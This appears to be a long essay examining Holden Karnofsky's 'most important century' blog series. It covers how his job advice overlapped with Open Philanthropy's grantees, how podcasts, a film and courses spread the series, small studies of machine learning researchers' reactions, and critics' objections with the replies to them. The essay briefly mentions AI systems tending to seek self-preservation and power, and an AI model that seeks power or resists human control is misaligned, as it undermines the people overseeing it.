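| Train for a technical job | AGI Safety Fundamentals, SERI MATS, MLAB | Open Philanthropy had supported all three |
| Work on government policy | Technology Policy Fellowships, Center for Security and Emerging Technology | The fellowships were Open Philanthropy's own; the center was a grantee |
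| Make forecasts | Metaculus, Good Judgment, HyperMind | Open Philanthropy had funded the first and contracted with the other two |
| Donate | Long-Term Future Fund | Open Philanthropy had supported it, and one of its employees chaired it |

Karnofsky also suggested 80,000 Hours, whose largest funder was Open Philanthropy, as a starting point for career advice. He named a few other programs without a funding disclosure, including the RAND Corporation's policy fellowships. His recommendations match Open Philanthropy's grantees least closely in information security. He considered the field badly neglected but named no grantee working in it, and for further reading he offered an 80,000 Hours report and an article by two of his colleagues.

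The overlap is large, as one would expect if the same beliefs guided Karnofsky's writing and his grantmaking. Open Philanthropy had already supported these organizations when he recommended them, so the jobs post cannot have caused that support. The OpenAI grant came more than four years before the series. In such cases the grants may have influenced the advice, since a funder knows its own grantees best.

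The 2021 posts could have influenced some of the other grants, but the disclosures don't include dates or amounts. Showing that they did would take more direct evidence, such as a grant write-up that relies on one of the posts or an applicant's account of their plans before reading one. Influence on careers is also hard to establish, because someone who read the jobs post and then joined Redwood Research might have planned to join anyway, particularly if they came from the community where both the blog and the organization were well known.

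By January 2024, Karnofsky thought it was time for many readers to stop waiting. *Good job opportunities for helping with the most important century* listed openings at the UK AI Safety Institute, three AI companies, several Washington fellowship programmes and METR, which he advised. Most of the jobs he knew best involved testing AI systems or writing rules for what should happen when tests show that a system is dangerous. He had spent the past year on that part of the plan, and it later became his job at Anthropic. He chose most of the employers because they focused strongly on AI and had at least ten openings on the 80,000 Hours job board.

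## How the series reached newcomers and grantees

Karnofsky wrote his job advice for people who already took the series seriously. People could first come across the series at several organizations that Open Philanthropy funded. One group of researchers read parts of it before he had published any.

### Draft posts in Oxford

That group had just joined the Research Scholars Programme at the Future of Humanity Institute. Nick Bostrom founded the institute at Oxford University in 2005 to study what its *FHI Final Report* calls "big-picture questions for human civilization". In 2021, the new scholars read drafts of several posts from the series, with permission, to start a discussion at one of their first meetings.

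One of them, Spencer Becker-Kahn, described the meeting about two years later in an essay criticizing the series. He remembered his disbelief that such clever colleagues seemed ready to accept an unusual view of the world on the basis of fairly informal writing. This is one person's impression, and he may have mistaken interest for agreement, but his account shows that people were using the series to introduce professional researchers to the subject before the series was public.

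Open Philanthropy was a large funder of the institute. In his acknowledgements, Becker-Kahn thanks both organizations for supporting him at various times while he worked on the essay.

### The blog, the forum and the recordings

Anyone could read the posts on Cold Takes from July 2021, and they also appeared as a sequence on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site. Open Philanthropy was a major funder of the Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs the forum. In his introduction to the sequence, Karnofsky complained that the possibility of a most important century got too little "attention, discussion, or investment", particularly from people who want to make the world better, a group that included the forum's regular readers.

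For listeners, he made *The "most important century" series (consolidated)*, a single episode containing every post, and put it in a separate feed for people who prefer to wait until a series is complete. With this episode, the PDF and the e-books available, hardly anyone who wanted the argument had to pay for it or read it on a screen.

Karnofsky published all these versions himself, and nothing suggests that a grant paid for them. But Open Philanthropy employed him, and he wrote much of the series in his own time, so he presumably wrote the rest at work. The number of people who read or listened to the series doesn't seem to be public.

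### Three interviews

The 80,000 Hours interview, *Holden Karnofsky on the most important century* (Wiblin and Harris, 2021), came out on August 19, 2021, before Cotra's guest post and the last two pieces in the series. Wiblin told listeners that most of them would need no introduction to Karnofsky, so he probably didn't expect many newcomers.

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Karnofsky compared the avant-garde of effective altruism to avant-garde jazz. Someone who enjoys Louis Armstrong may ask a lifelong fan for recommendations and hear only a person screeching into a horn. In effective altruism, he thought, people start by buying bed nets and keep asking whether they could help more. They come to care about farm animals, then people not yet born, and eventually digital people living near other stars. He said much of what he was trying to do was "bring people along" that route.

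The episode's description said that Karnofsky hoped to encourage more people to join his efforts. Good Ventures, the donors' foundation, repeated that description on its website. It was therefore advertising an interview with the man who advised it on where to give, conducted by 80,000 Hours, which its money helped support. 80,000 Hours disclosed its side of this relationship to listeners.

Karnofsky reached a much broader audience on October 5, 2021, when he appeared on Ezra Klein's *New York Times* podcast. In the introduction, Klein (2021, *Transcript*) warned that the episode would go to "some very strange places" and was unusual for the show. Klein began with GiveWell, malaria nets and the history of philanthropy, and left the wildest predictions until the end. Listeners who had never heard of effective altruism therefore got to know Karnofsky as a careful judge of charities before they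 heard his predictions about the galaxy.

Klein had given a lot of his own money through GiveWell and said that effective altruists had influenced him, but he admitted to having "a lot of trouble believing" some of the predictions. He thought they were worth considering anyway, because they might help people see the present more clearly. Open Philanthropy posted the transcript on its site.

In the third interview, *Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century*, Dwarkesh Patel questioned Karnofsky for almost two hours on a podcast then called *The Lunar Society*. Patel read out Karnofsky's remark from a 2014 debate that he could see how to do a lot of good in Africa but saw no such path for the far future. Karnofsky attributed a little more than half of his change of mind to years of further thought and to learning what people could do to reduce the risk. He attributed nearly all the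 rest to the progress of deep learning since 2014.

Patel also asked whether the strangeness of our era was a reason to expect transformative AI, or whether AI was the reason to call the era strange. Karnofsky answered that his central claim was about AI, and that the posts on how weird our time is were "just a response to an objection", the one that had bothered him most in 2014. He had chosen the series title so that nobody could accuse him of hiding how big his claim was.

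That answer would have helped some students. In its opening week, at least one introductory course assigned a post about the strangeness of our era as the only core reading from the series, so students got Karnofsky's reply to the objection without the claim people were objecting to.

### The film

In 2022, Rational Animations, a YouTube channel that makes animated films about ideas, turned the series into a video. Matthew Barnett wrote most of the script and added some material of his own. Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, contributed several paragraphs while giving feedback, and Karnofsky reviewed the text and suggested changes.

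The film explains accelerating growth with a pile of gold that begins the day as a single piece. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so the pile has only 16 pieces at 10:30 p.m. but becomes infinite at midnight. The narrator then gives David Roodman's date for when the world economy would reach the same point, roughly 2047, and tells viewers not to take it too seriously.

This is much easier to follow than an equation, but the film still covers economic history, copied people and AI forecasting in one sitting. Halfway through, one viewer had lost track of the original point and had to take a break. The viewer suggested making three shorter videos.

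### What the courses assigned

Students in introductory courses were more likely to read single posts from the series than its whole argument. The best documented case is AGI Safety Fundamentals, a course that newcomers to AI safety could take in a discussion group or on their own. Richard Ngo compiled its *AGI Safety Fundamentals alignment curriculum* for people from a wide range of backgrounds and did not try to teach programming.

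*AGI safety fundamentals curriculum and application*, the version from about early 2022, lists four core readings for the first week, with an estimated total reading time of 80 minutes. Karnofsky's post on biological anchors was the longest, at 30 minutes. Participants therefore read about when transformative AI might arrive a week before they studied how it might come to have the wrong goals.

Columbia University's effective altruism group made the same choice in its reading group on AI safety. It required the biological anchors post in the first week, but made the summary of the whole series and Karnofsky's post on where the experts stood optional. The organizers also listed some opposing views as optional material, such as Ben Garfinkel's talk *How sure are we about this AI stuff?* The syllabus, which is undated but cites work from 2022, does not include either of the posts in which Karnofsky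 named the weak points of his argument.

In the post that both courses required, Karnofsky explains Cotra's report, and the courses mainly used him as a clear writer on her forecast. A student could have finished all the required reading at Columbia without learning that he thought there was a 15 to 30 percent chance that we live in the most important century.

General courses on effective altruism and existential risk drew on the more cosmic posts. The *EA Handbook*, an introduction to the movement, has a "Hinge of history" section in its chapter *What could the future hold?*, named after the question William MacAskill made well known. The section's only reading is Karnofsky's *This Can't Go On*. The chapter also includes two essays by people with doubts about longtermism, but MacAskill's sceptical paper on the hinge of history is not among the main readings.

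*More to explore on 'What could the future hold?'*, posted on July 7, 2022, lists further optional readings for the EA Handbook (2022). They include *All Possible Views About Humanity's Future Are Wild* and several pieces from Open Philanthropy, among them Roodman's report on the human trajectory. *Introducing the Existential Risks Introductory Course (ERIC)* describes a course that made *All Possible Views* a core reading in the first week, alongside 100 minutes of Toby Ord's *The Precipice*. The course also introduced students to a serious criticism straight away by assigning a paper on the drawbacks of the "techno-utopian approach" to existential risk.

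The handbook still listed *This Can't Go On* as a main reading in February 2026. The Centre for Effective Altruism was still recommending Ngo's curriculum to local groups in October 2023, but Ngo had announced a new version for that year, which may not have kept the same readings.

Newer courses appear to have switched to more recent material, at least in their opening weeks. A student group called BASIS began its 2025 policy fellowship with two articles from that year. MIT AI Alignment's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026) has a week called "Transformative AI and Current Trajectory". "Transformative AI" is Open Philanthropy's old term, but the week covers capability trends and the time-horizon method of forecasting. Teachers have a good reason to drop the biological anchors post, since Cotra herself abandoned the dates in it long ago.

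### Who paid for the channels

| Channel | Date | What people met there | Open Philanthropy funding at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Humanity Institute | 2021, before publication | Drafts of several posts | Yes |
| Cold Takes | From July 2021 | The whole series | No known grant, but it employed the author |
| Effective Altruism Forum | From 2021 | The whole series | Yes, through the Centre for Effective Altruism |
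| Audio and e-book editions | 2021–2022 | The whole series | No known grant |
| 80,000 Hours | August 2021 | Interview | Yes, as one of its biggest funders |
| Ezra Klein | October 2021 | Interview | No known grant |
| Dwarkesh Patel | 2022 or early 2023 | Interview | No known grant |
| Rational Animations | 2022 | Film | Unclear, though two of its staff worked on the script |
| AGI Safety Fundamentals | About early 2022 | Biological anchors post (core) | Yes, by February 2023 at the latest |
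| *EA Handbook* | From 2022 | *This Can't Go On* (main), *All Possible Views* (optional) | Yes, through the Centre for Effective Altruism |
| Existential Risks Introductory Course | After July 2021 | *All Possible Views* (core) | Unclear |
| Columbia reading group | 2022 or later | Biological anchors post (required), two other pieces (optional) | Unclear |

Open Philanthropy funded at least five of these twelve channels, which were run by four organizations. Nothing suggests that it asked any of them to promote the series or made a grant conditional on their doing so. Most of the people who ran them belonged to the community in which the ideas had developed, and many would probably have used a clear, free introduction regardless of its author. Still, a newcomer who encountered the same view on the podcast, in a course and on the forum was hearing it from organizations that shared a funder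 as well as a community.

### What machine learning researchers thought

This evidence concerns only people's exposure to the posts. The closest thing to a test of whether the posts changed anyone's mind is a small 2022 pilot study by Vael Gates and Collin Burns. Gates had already interviewed around 100 AI researchers about their views on risk.

Gates and Burns randomly selected authors from the 2021 editions of NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, the leading machine learning conferences, and 28 took part, though a few of the readings had 29 or 30 participants. Participants went through the same eight introductions to AI safety in a set order. Some were excerpts, and participants could watch the recorded talks or read the transcripts. They rated each item from 1 to 7 on how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was.

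The table roughly ranks the items for each question, with 1 as the best. Items with the same number in a column came out about level.

| Reading | Liked | Agreed with | Informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacob Steinhardt, *More Is Different for AI* (2022) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Vael Gates, talk on researchers' perceptions of AI (2022) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Sam Bowman, essay for language researchers (2022) | 3 | 2 | 3 |
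| John Schulman, *Frequent Arguments About Alignment* (2021) | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Stuart Russell, *Of Myths and Moonshine* (2014) | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Paul Christiano, talk on current alignment work (2019) | 4 | No result | 4 |
| Ajeya Cotra, guest post from the series (2021) | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Joe Carlsmith, talk on power-seeking AI (2021) | 5 | 3 | 5 |

Cotra's post, with its analogy of a child hiring an adult to run a company, came second from last overall. The researchers found it about as informative as the pieces by Schulman, who worked at OpenAI, and Russell, who co-wrote a standard AI textbook, but they liked it less and agreed with it less. Carlsmith, whose piece came last, also worked at Open Philanthropy.

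In their comments, participants said they would rather hear from AI researchers. They disliked philosophical approaches and an emphasis on fear or existential risk, and wanted realism and empirical evidence. Gates and Burns liked the Christiano, Cotra and Carlsmith pieces, and noted that effective altruists tended to like them too. They concluded that the community's favourite introductions might not work on machine learning researchers, who would need shorter, more technical ones by their peers.

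This is limited evidence, because the sample was only twenty-eight people and the set order means that one reading may have coloured reactions to the next. Gates also wrote the talk that came second. More importantly, nobody in the study read anything by Karnofsky. His posts might have done worse than Cotra's, because he is not an AI researcher and starts with the settlement of the galaxy, or better, because he spends so much time on the reader's doubts.

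The study also didn't measure whether any reading changed people's views of the risk. Cotra and Carlsmith were probably the most direct about the possibility of catastrophe, so participants may have rated them lower more for their conclusions than for their writing. A gentler introduction might be more popular but leave readers less worried.

### An experiment on changing minds

A later survey did measure changes of opinion. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people with a background in machine learning and got answers from 111. The respondents rated their agreement with nine statements, such as "catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated", then read one of four short passages, chosen at random, and rated the statements again.

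Three of the passages were warnings by Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth, for comparison, was an ordinary *Wired* article that mentioned neither general AI nor existential risk. Readers found Russell's passage the most convincing. On average, they were slightly more concerned afterwards, but the change was too small to show that the readings had any effect.

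Only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, about 22 per passage, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. The passages also took less than five minutes to read. A long series read by choice over several weeks might well have a larger effect, although people who choose to read one are probably somewhat interested already.

Field suspects that many sceptics don't know the field's basic concepts, because people who knew them tended to be more worried. If so, good introductions should help. But the link was weak. The correlation between knowing the term "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek things like self-preservation, and thinking the risks overstated was -0.23, which accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in answers. Causation could also run the other way, since people who are already worried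 have more reason to learn the terms.

### How people say they entered the field

One could also ask people what drew them in. Between September and November 2020, Eli Rose and Claire Zabel of Open Philanthropy surveyed 217 people, most of them involved or interested in longtermist work, to help decide which recruitment efforts to fund. The series did not exist yet, so the answers aren't direct evidence about it, but they do show what a piece of writing could be expected to achieve.

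When respondents named the few biggest influences on them, organizations got about 40 percent of the credit, conversations with individuals about 30 percent, and books, blog posts and other content about 15 percent. But a few authors mattered as much as whole organizations, among them Bostrom, Yudkowsky and the philosopher Peter Singer. The most influential organizations included 80,000 Hours, the Centre for Effective Altruism and the Future of Humanity Institute, all of which would soon help spread the series.

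Open Philanthropy had invited people whom its staff and advisers already considered promising, and Rose acknowledged that this made the survey mostly a record of success stories. It would not include anyone who read an introduction, disliked it and never came back. Dividing the credit would also be difficult in a similar survey today, because a person who first heard Karnofsky on the 80,000 Hours podcast might name the podcast, the series or the friend who recommended it.

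There seems to be no public measure of how many people changed their minds or careers because of the series, only a handful of personal accounts. In course notes titled *AI Safety Summary (Q1 2023 Cohort)*, Reynolds (2023) put the chance of transformative AI this century at about 80 percent, based mainly on Cotra's report, and then cited Karnofsky's estimate of two thirds. Reynolds clearly formed a view from this material, but the two sources are not independent, because Karnofsky had relied heavily on Cotra.

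A viewer of the Rational Animations film had a more complicated reaction. Without the film, they would have read the series months later or not at all. They had expected the series to be unconvincing, and they found the film unconvincing. In their view, it skipped over how governments would react and why anyone should expect current methods to lead to general AI. But they still expected some form of transformative AI this century, worried about safety and were looking for a job in the field. They said they were criticizing the argument to find reasons for their belief other than deference to high-status people in the movement.

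## Critics of the reasoning and the style, and the replies

Becker-Kahn, who had been surprised in Oxford by how readily his colleagues accepted the draft posts, published the fullest critique of the series on the Effective Altruism Forum in the spring of 2023. He argued that Karnofsky had stated the main claim so loosely that nobody could tell what would refute it, and that this looseness made the series more persuasive. He barely disputed what Karnofsky said about AI, and he added that he was not accusing Karnofsky of dishonesty.

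### A claim without a yardstick

The series' summary says "we could be in the most important century of all time for humanity". Becker-Kahn argued that comparing centuries requires either a quantity called importance that people can estimate for each century or a condition that a century has to meet, and he found neither.

*Some additional detail on what I mean by "most important century"* (Karnofsky, 2021) gives the phrase two meanings. The first is that this century is the most important for humanity, due to a transition to a world where humans as we know them are no longer the main force. The second is that it is the most important for all intelligent life in our galaxy, because the values of a very stable civilization could persist for billions of years. Becker-Kahn objected that the words "due to" put an argument inside the definition, and compared this to calling 4 the most important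 number because it equals 2 + 2.

One defender replied in the comments that the idea is hard to define but "we all kind of get the intention". Becker-Kahn thought this was the problem, because many people who accept a vague claim would disagree about any precise version of it.

A forum discussion from August 2021 suggests that he was right. A reader of Karnofsky's post on the burden of proof asked how many more revolutions as big as the one from AI might follow before a stable galactic civilization exists. If there are nine more, spread over nine later centuries, ours has no better claim to being the most important than the others. Another reader replied that a century's importance depends on how much of all remaining technological change happens in it, not on the size of any one event, and that AI could speed things up so much that several of the nine happen in this century. The two readers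 could have agreed about AI and still disagreed about the title, because they measured importance differently.

In a footnote, Karnofsky suggests yet another way to judge a century's importance, by how predictably its people can shape what replaces humans as the main force. He considers the objection that people in the Cold War had more influence than we do over how AI turns out. He replies that the effects of earlier actions were chaotic and unpredictable compared with those of actions closer to the transition.

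That definition is usable and, as Becker-Kahn asked, doesn't mention any fact about our own century, but readers have to assemble it themselves. Becker-Kahn was right about the text on both points, though Karnofsky could have fixed the problem in a sentence or two. Becker-Kahn went too far in claiming that the vagueness prevents detailed disagreement. Economists and forum readers disagreed in detail about growth and automation without settling what "important" meant.

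### The missing number

Becker-Kahn also complained that "could" has no probability attached. He acknowledged that Karnofsky gives an estimate of 15 to 30 percent in the post on the burden of proof, but objected that it arrives late and applies to the claim "in one sense or another". A reader who has finished the series may assume that "could" meant whatever level of confidence they now have.

This charge is only partly fair. Karnofsky gave separate probabilities for transformative AI and for what might follow it, and anyone who reads the whole series can find and dispute them. People who read only one post for a course could easily miss them, but that is at least as much the fault of the course. Still, he could have put the range in the opening summary with little effort.

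### Being open to wild ideas

Much of Becker-Kahn's essay is about how Karnofsky handles disbelief. Karnofsky calls his own claims "wild" and "wacky", tells readers they "should be ready for anything", and guesses that they suspect him of "delusions of grandeur". Becker-Kahn compared this to the familiar opening "What I'm about to say might sound crazy, but...", which encourages people to lower their guard. He thought it also made agreement attractive, because sharing Karnofsky's view of the future is more exciting than remaining a sober sceptic, particularly for young idealists who came to effective altruism looking for a purpose.

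Becker-Kahn also saw a mistake in reasoning behind the rhetoric. Karnofsky had written that over several decades we should be "quite open to very wacky, disruptive, even revolutionary changes", and that careful forecasts can therefore be credible even if they involve a lot of guesswork. Becker-Kahn replied that if nobody knows when transformative AI will arrive, it might also arrive much later, so a forecaster needs especially good reasons to say that it will come before 2100.

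Who is right depends on what the reader already believed. Suppose someone's best guess is the year 2200, with a bell curve of uncertainty around it. Increasing the standard deviation from 30 to 100 years raises the chance of arrival by 2100 from about 0.04 percent to 16 percent. If the best guess is 2060, increasing the standard deviation from 15 to 40 years instead lowers that chance from over 99 percent to 84 percent. Karnofsky's appeal to openness is therefore a good answer to people who feel sure that such AI is centuries away, but it is not evidence for his own dates.

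Becker-Kahn made a similar point about the signs that our century is unusual. An unusual fact can make an unlikely claim credible only if the claim is reasonably likely given that fact, and Karnofsky never showed that fast economic growth makes transformative AI likely in the same century. This criticism is fair for growth, but Karnofsky's argument that we live very early in a long future has the right form, and it provides most of his answer to the base-rate objection. DeBoer's *The Temporal Copernican Principle* made that objection to AI enthusiasts in general in 2024, and a reader compared it to quoting the odds of a plane crash after a wing has come off.

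Another forum reader compared the series to millenarianism, the belief of many religious groups that an unseen force would soon sweep society away. Those groups were all wrong, so perhaps Karnofsky is too. The comparison is a good reason to distrust one's own excitement, but it is less persuasive now than it was in 2021 because AI has progressed so fast since then.

Becker-Kahn suspected that the amount of detail also helps to persuade readers. Digital people, misaligned AI and a civilization that fills the galaxy all sound like things that belong in a very important century, so each one makes the story feel more plausible, even though each would make the conclusion less probable if the argument depends on all of them. He could not tell which of them the argument depends on.

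### The slower future

Becker-Kahn was particularly puzzled by Karnofsky's remark that someone who expects settling the galaxy to take 100,000 years has the same view as he does "in the scheme of things". He objected that a difference of 1,000 centuries is hardly a detail if the claim is about this century.

Becker-Kahn's charge fails because a commenter's reading is better. On that reading, Karnofsky was comparing the two views only in how special they make our time, and had said himself that the slower one is less urgent.

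The first post doesn't clearly answer his question about which parts the argument needs. The argument depends on settling the galaxy only for its claim about all intelligent life in the galaxy, not for its claim about humanity.

### Blog posts and rigour

Becker-Kahn opened his essay by quoting Karnofsky's phrase about examining strange possibilities with as much rigour as possible, and called it almost ridiculous to suggest that Karnofsky had done so here. A commenter checked the original post on Cold Takes, where Karnofsky wrote that his work at GiveWell and Open Philanthropy had taught him to be open to strange possibilities "while critically examining them with as much rigor as possible". Karnofsky was describing a general habit, and although he said he had put a lot of work into examining this idea, he did not claim that the posts were as rigorous as possible. Another reader who had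 repeated the accusation then corrected his comment.

Becker-Kahn thought his paraphrase was fair. He believed Karnofsky wanted readers to think he had studied the subject rigorously for years, but also to remember, wherever the writing was vague, that these were only blog posts. The quotation was misleading, but the reply has some merit, because Karnofsky's sentence does ask readers to trust work they can't see in the posts.

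Several commenters said that Karnofsky was aiming for accessible posts, not philosophy papers. This is a good defence of the informal tone, and readers who wanted more detail could turn to the technical reports. It is a weaker defence of the reasoning that connects those reports, because he wrote the series to show how they fitted together. One reader noted that the blog's menu described the series as the core of its AI content, so people could reasonably hold it to a high standard. Another suggested that Karnofsky had been discussing these questions with economists such as Robin Hanson for so long that he started in the middle of the conversation.

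Becker-Kahn also said he would be embarrassed to recommend the series if he wanted academics to take him seriously. The small study of machine learning researchers slightly supports his view, though none of the participants read Karnofsky.

### A title its author could do without

Karnofsky ended his post on the title's meaning by saying that he might be wrong about the "most important century" but would still think the series' general idea was "importantly right". He had chosen the phrase partly "as a wake-up call about how high the stakes seem to be". Becker-Kahn asked what the series had been trying to establish, if not the claim in its title. He wondered whether Karnofsky had a fundraiser's habit of overselling a cause. He also noted that Karnofsky was still writing in 2023 about how to help with the most important century, as if the claim were settled.

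Karnofsky had already defended the title in the 2021 forum discussion. The reader who asked about later revolutions wanted him to argue that AI will be "really, really big" and to drop the comparison with everything afterwards, because it makes little difference to what anyone should do now. Karnofsky said he had struggled with this. He agreed that the title could be false even if the spirit of the series was right, and that it was substantially less likely to be true than the claim that transformative AI would arrive this century. But he thought a phrase like "extraordinarily important century" would not convey how strong his claim was. The reader then suggested a comparison with the past, such as predicting more change this century than in all the time since the invention of agriculture. Karnofsky found the idea interesting but kept his title.

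This is the strongest of Becker-Kahn's charges. The reason Karnofsky gave Dwarkesh Patel was that he didn't want to hide the size of his claim. That would be a good reason if he thought the claim was probably true, but he estimates the odds at somewhere between 2 to 1 and 6 to 1 against it. The charge does only limited damage to the case for AI safety work, which just requires a reasonable chance that AI will transform the world soon and go badly. The phrase is still associated with Karnofsky. Spencer Greenberg used it as the title of his August 2025 interview with him on *Clearer Thinking*.

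### Why every objection can look weak

Becker-Kahn expected defenders to complain that he hadn't identified a false premise. He answered with a point from *But Have They Engaged with the Arguments?*, a blog post by the economist Philip Trammell. Suppose an argument has ten steps, and 90 percent of the people who reach each step accept it. If 1,000 people start, this is what happens at some of the steps:

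| Step | People who reach it | People who reject it and leave |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 2 | 900 | 90 |
| 3 | 810 | 81 |
| 5 | 656 | 66 |
| 10 | 387 | 39 |

About 350 people accept the conclusion and about 650 do not. But whichever step a sceptic rejects, 90 percent of the people who considered that step disagree with her, including many sceptics who rejected a later one. Believers may also feel that only people who accepted the first five steps have really engaged with the argument, and 59 percent of those people accept the conclusion. So believers can truthfully say that most people who engage agree with them, and that almost everyone who understands a given objection finds it weak, even though nearly two thirds of the people who started have rejected the argument.

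Trammell concludes that believers should give some weight to the disagreement itself, including the fact that many people never bother to engage. The right amount is hard to determine. If each of the ten steps has a 90 percent chance of being true, independently of the others, the conclusion has a 35 percent chance. But just as many people would drop out of the argument if every step were true and each person had a 10 percent chance of misjudging each one. Distinguishing these cases requires knowing why people drop out. Someone who rejects a step after studying it provides more evidence against the argument than someone who finds the whole subject silly.

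The example also assumes that the conclusion depends on every step. If there were a second, independent argument of the same quality for the same conclusion, the chance that at least one was sound would be about 58 percent. People worried about AI often make a similar reply, that a catastrophe could happen in many different ways. This reply helps Karnofsky less, because the strongest version of his claim is true only if all three events in his forecast happen.

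Becker-Kahn thought the effort of criticizing a vague argument made the problem worse. A critic has to make the argument precise before attacking it, as MacAskill had to do with the philosopher Derek Parfit's claim that we may live at the most critical time in history. Few people will do this for work they consider poor, and its supporters can then mistake their silence for approval. In the comments, one reader said it would have been more exciting if Becker-Kahn had built the strongest version of Karnofsky's case and then refuted it. Joshua Blake replied that building it was Karnofsky's job, since Karnofsky was asking people to raise their odds by a factor of millions.

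That seems right about who bears the burden of proof. But critics could use Trammell's point to dismiss any long argument without saying what is wrong with it. It is a reason for believers to be less confident, but it doesn't replace examining the individual steps.

### What comes after this century

*Why this isn't the most important century*, written for a blog prize in July 2022, disputes a specific step in Karnofsky's reasoning. It calls his claim a prophecy, arguing that every century since the Enlightenment has been the most important so far and that future people will know things nobody can imagine now. It concludes that calling ours the most important century of all time assumes that progress will stop or that later choices will matter less. The essay still accepts Karnofsky's call for vigilance, on the grounds that people in every age have needed it.

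The essay overlooks Karnofsky's argument that later choices might matter less because this century's technology could lock in a society's values or rulers. It also takes "most important" to mean "worst". But it raises a real problem. A forum reader who tried to restate the claim without the word "important" took Karnofsky to mean that humanity is in a brief, dangerous bottleneck and will be much safer afterwards. The reader agreed that it takes a leap to predict no new existential threats in the trillions of years after that.

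Another reader found Karnofsky more convincing but still gave the essay a strong upvote, because it seemed unfair to expect a newcomer to match someone who had spent years on the subject and had many knowledgeable people to read his drafts. The reader lacked the time and energy to explain what was wrong with the essay, and remarked that silently downvoting was a lot easier for everyone. Becker-Kahn described the same thing a year later, although in this case the neglected work was the criticism.

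Philosophers call the supposed bottleneck the "time of perils". The philosopher David Thorstad, who has written several papers criticizing effective altruism, finds the arguments for it inconclusive. He was not writing about Karnofsky's series, but the series depends on a similar claim. If later centuries are just as dangerous or open to influence, ours is only one of many important ones.

Thorstad says he calls the arguments inconclusive and leaves readers to decide how badly they fail and what probability follows. If he ended a paper by giving the time of perils a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰, he says, people would rightly object that he hadn't supported the figure. Karnofsky did estimate a similar probability, the chance that whatever replaces humans could build a lasting civilization, though none of the five reports behind the series tries to estimate it. In Karnofsky's defence, a funder has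 to act on some estimate, and critics can dispute a number more easily than a hint. But Thorstad's caution seems more appropriate given how little anyone knows about the next billion years.

### Dan Luu on the forecasts

The programmer Dan Luu criticized the forecasts themselves. The dispute began when the economist Tyler Cowen asked how well past thinkers had predicted the future, including those who didn't become famous for being right. In *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, Karnofsky described this question as a common reason for doubting the series. He used a study in which Arb Research, a forecasting and research group, checked old predictions by three science fiction writers. Isaac Asimov got about half of his right. Arthur C. Clarke had a similar score with less impressive predictions, and Robert Heinlein's was closer to 35 percent.

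Karnofsky judged this record "fine", though he admitted that there was no clear benchmark for telling fine from bad. He expected modern forecasts to do better. The science fiction writers had mostly made casual predictions, whereas Open Philanthropy's staff had spent thousands of hours weighing evidence and had practised giving well-calibrated probabilities.

Luu's *Futurist prediction methods and accuracy* (September 2022) reached a much harsher verdict on a different group, taken from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists. None of those he could score got more than 10 percent right. Ray Kurzweil, who expected technology to accelerate in almost every area, got 4 out of 59. People with deep knowledge of an industry did better. The software engineer Steve Yegge, for example, got about half right. But Luu chose these people from memory and acknowledged that this could bias the comparison.

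Luu accused Karnofsky of "rounding up" the evidence. His main example was a project in which volunteers graded 105 of Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 on a five-point scale from true to false. Karnofsky took it to show that 12 percent were true. But that figure came from adding up every vote, and because volunteers had skipped questions as they liked, predictions with more votes counted more. When Luu averaged the grades for each prediction, only 3 of the 105 came out as true.

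Luu was right about the method, but his own reading is severe because he counted near misses as misses. Only 32 of Kurzweil's predictions came out as clearly false, and the remaining 70 were somewhere in between. Whether Kurzweil's record looks mediocre or hopeless depends mostly on how one counts those 70.

Luu also argued that the result of Cotra's report on biological anchors depends heavily on how much more computing a dollar will buy. With no improvement after 2025, the model gives a 34 percent chance of transformative AI, and with unlimited free computing it gives 88 percent. Cotra expected a million-fold improvement and treated 10,000-fold as conservative. Luu thought she had no basis for these figures and was not an expert on computer chips. He called the resulting probabilities "window dressing" and would have had more confidence in a plain guess, because an elaborate model can make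 a guess look like a finding.

This affects the claim in the series' title less than it might seem. Replacing Karnofsky's two thirds with 34 percent would lower the product of his three probabilities from 17 percent to about 9 percent, though Luu thought even 34 percent was too high without a strong argument for it. A sceptic could lower the product much further by changing the other two probabilities.

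Luu also reported a complaint by the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist that Karnofsky's summary of the report on explosive growth was substantially more optimistic than the report itself and left out at least one major concern. If so, this is a serious fault in a popular series, since most people read a summary so they don't have to read the report.

Linch (2022) posted a link to Luu's essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, where readers defended careful forecasting. Zach Stein-Perlman, who had not read the essay, argued that other people's bad predictions should barely change anyone's view of a serious analysis like Cotra's, because people can examine the analysis directly. David Johnston thought Luu's essay was good but disagreed that, for people without deep knowledge, probabilities are useful only for showing when they are guessing. He recommended spreading probability as evenly as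 one's knowledge allows. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that expert political forecasts more than a few years ahead do little better than chance, and Johnston pointed out that "chance" here means using this method with no knowledge.

Events have since supported one of Luu's points, that the model could not justify confidence in particular dates. Cotra had already revised hers a month before his essay appeared. But her original dates were too late, whereas Kurzweil's were too early. Luu had not predicted slow progress. He said that a 10, 50 or 80 percent chance of transformative AI by 2100 all sounded plausible as guesses.

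Karnofsky does not seem to have replied publicly to either Luu or Becker-Kahn. In 2021, though, he answered several objections under his own posts. One sceptic of explosive growth pointed out that the world economy had doubled three times since 1965 while its growth rate fell by almost half, apparently for the first time in history. Karnofsky strongly agreed that this mattered, and said he would have written a very different series if growth had not slowed and ideas had not become harder to find. He thought economic history made an explosion plausible but did not strongly imply one, and the evidence about AI itself took him above even odds for this century.

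## What follows when the grantmaker also writes the argument

Becker-Kahn's last complaint was that Karnofsky's readers deferred to him more than his expertise and track record could explain. He thought too many of them had "swallowed the message" of a powerful figure without showing him the respect of criticizing it properly.

Karnofsky was powerful largely because he helped decide who got money. That alone doesn't make his readers' agreement suspicious, since they may agree because he is right. A funder's published view can become a field's shared view in at least five ways, each of which would leave different evidence.

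| Route | How it works | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
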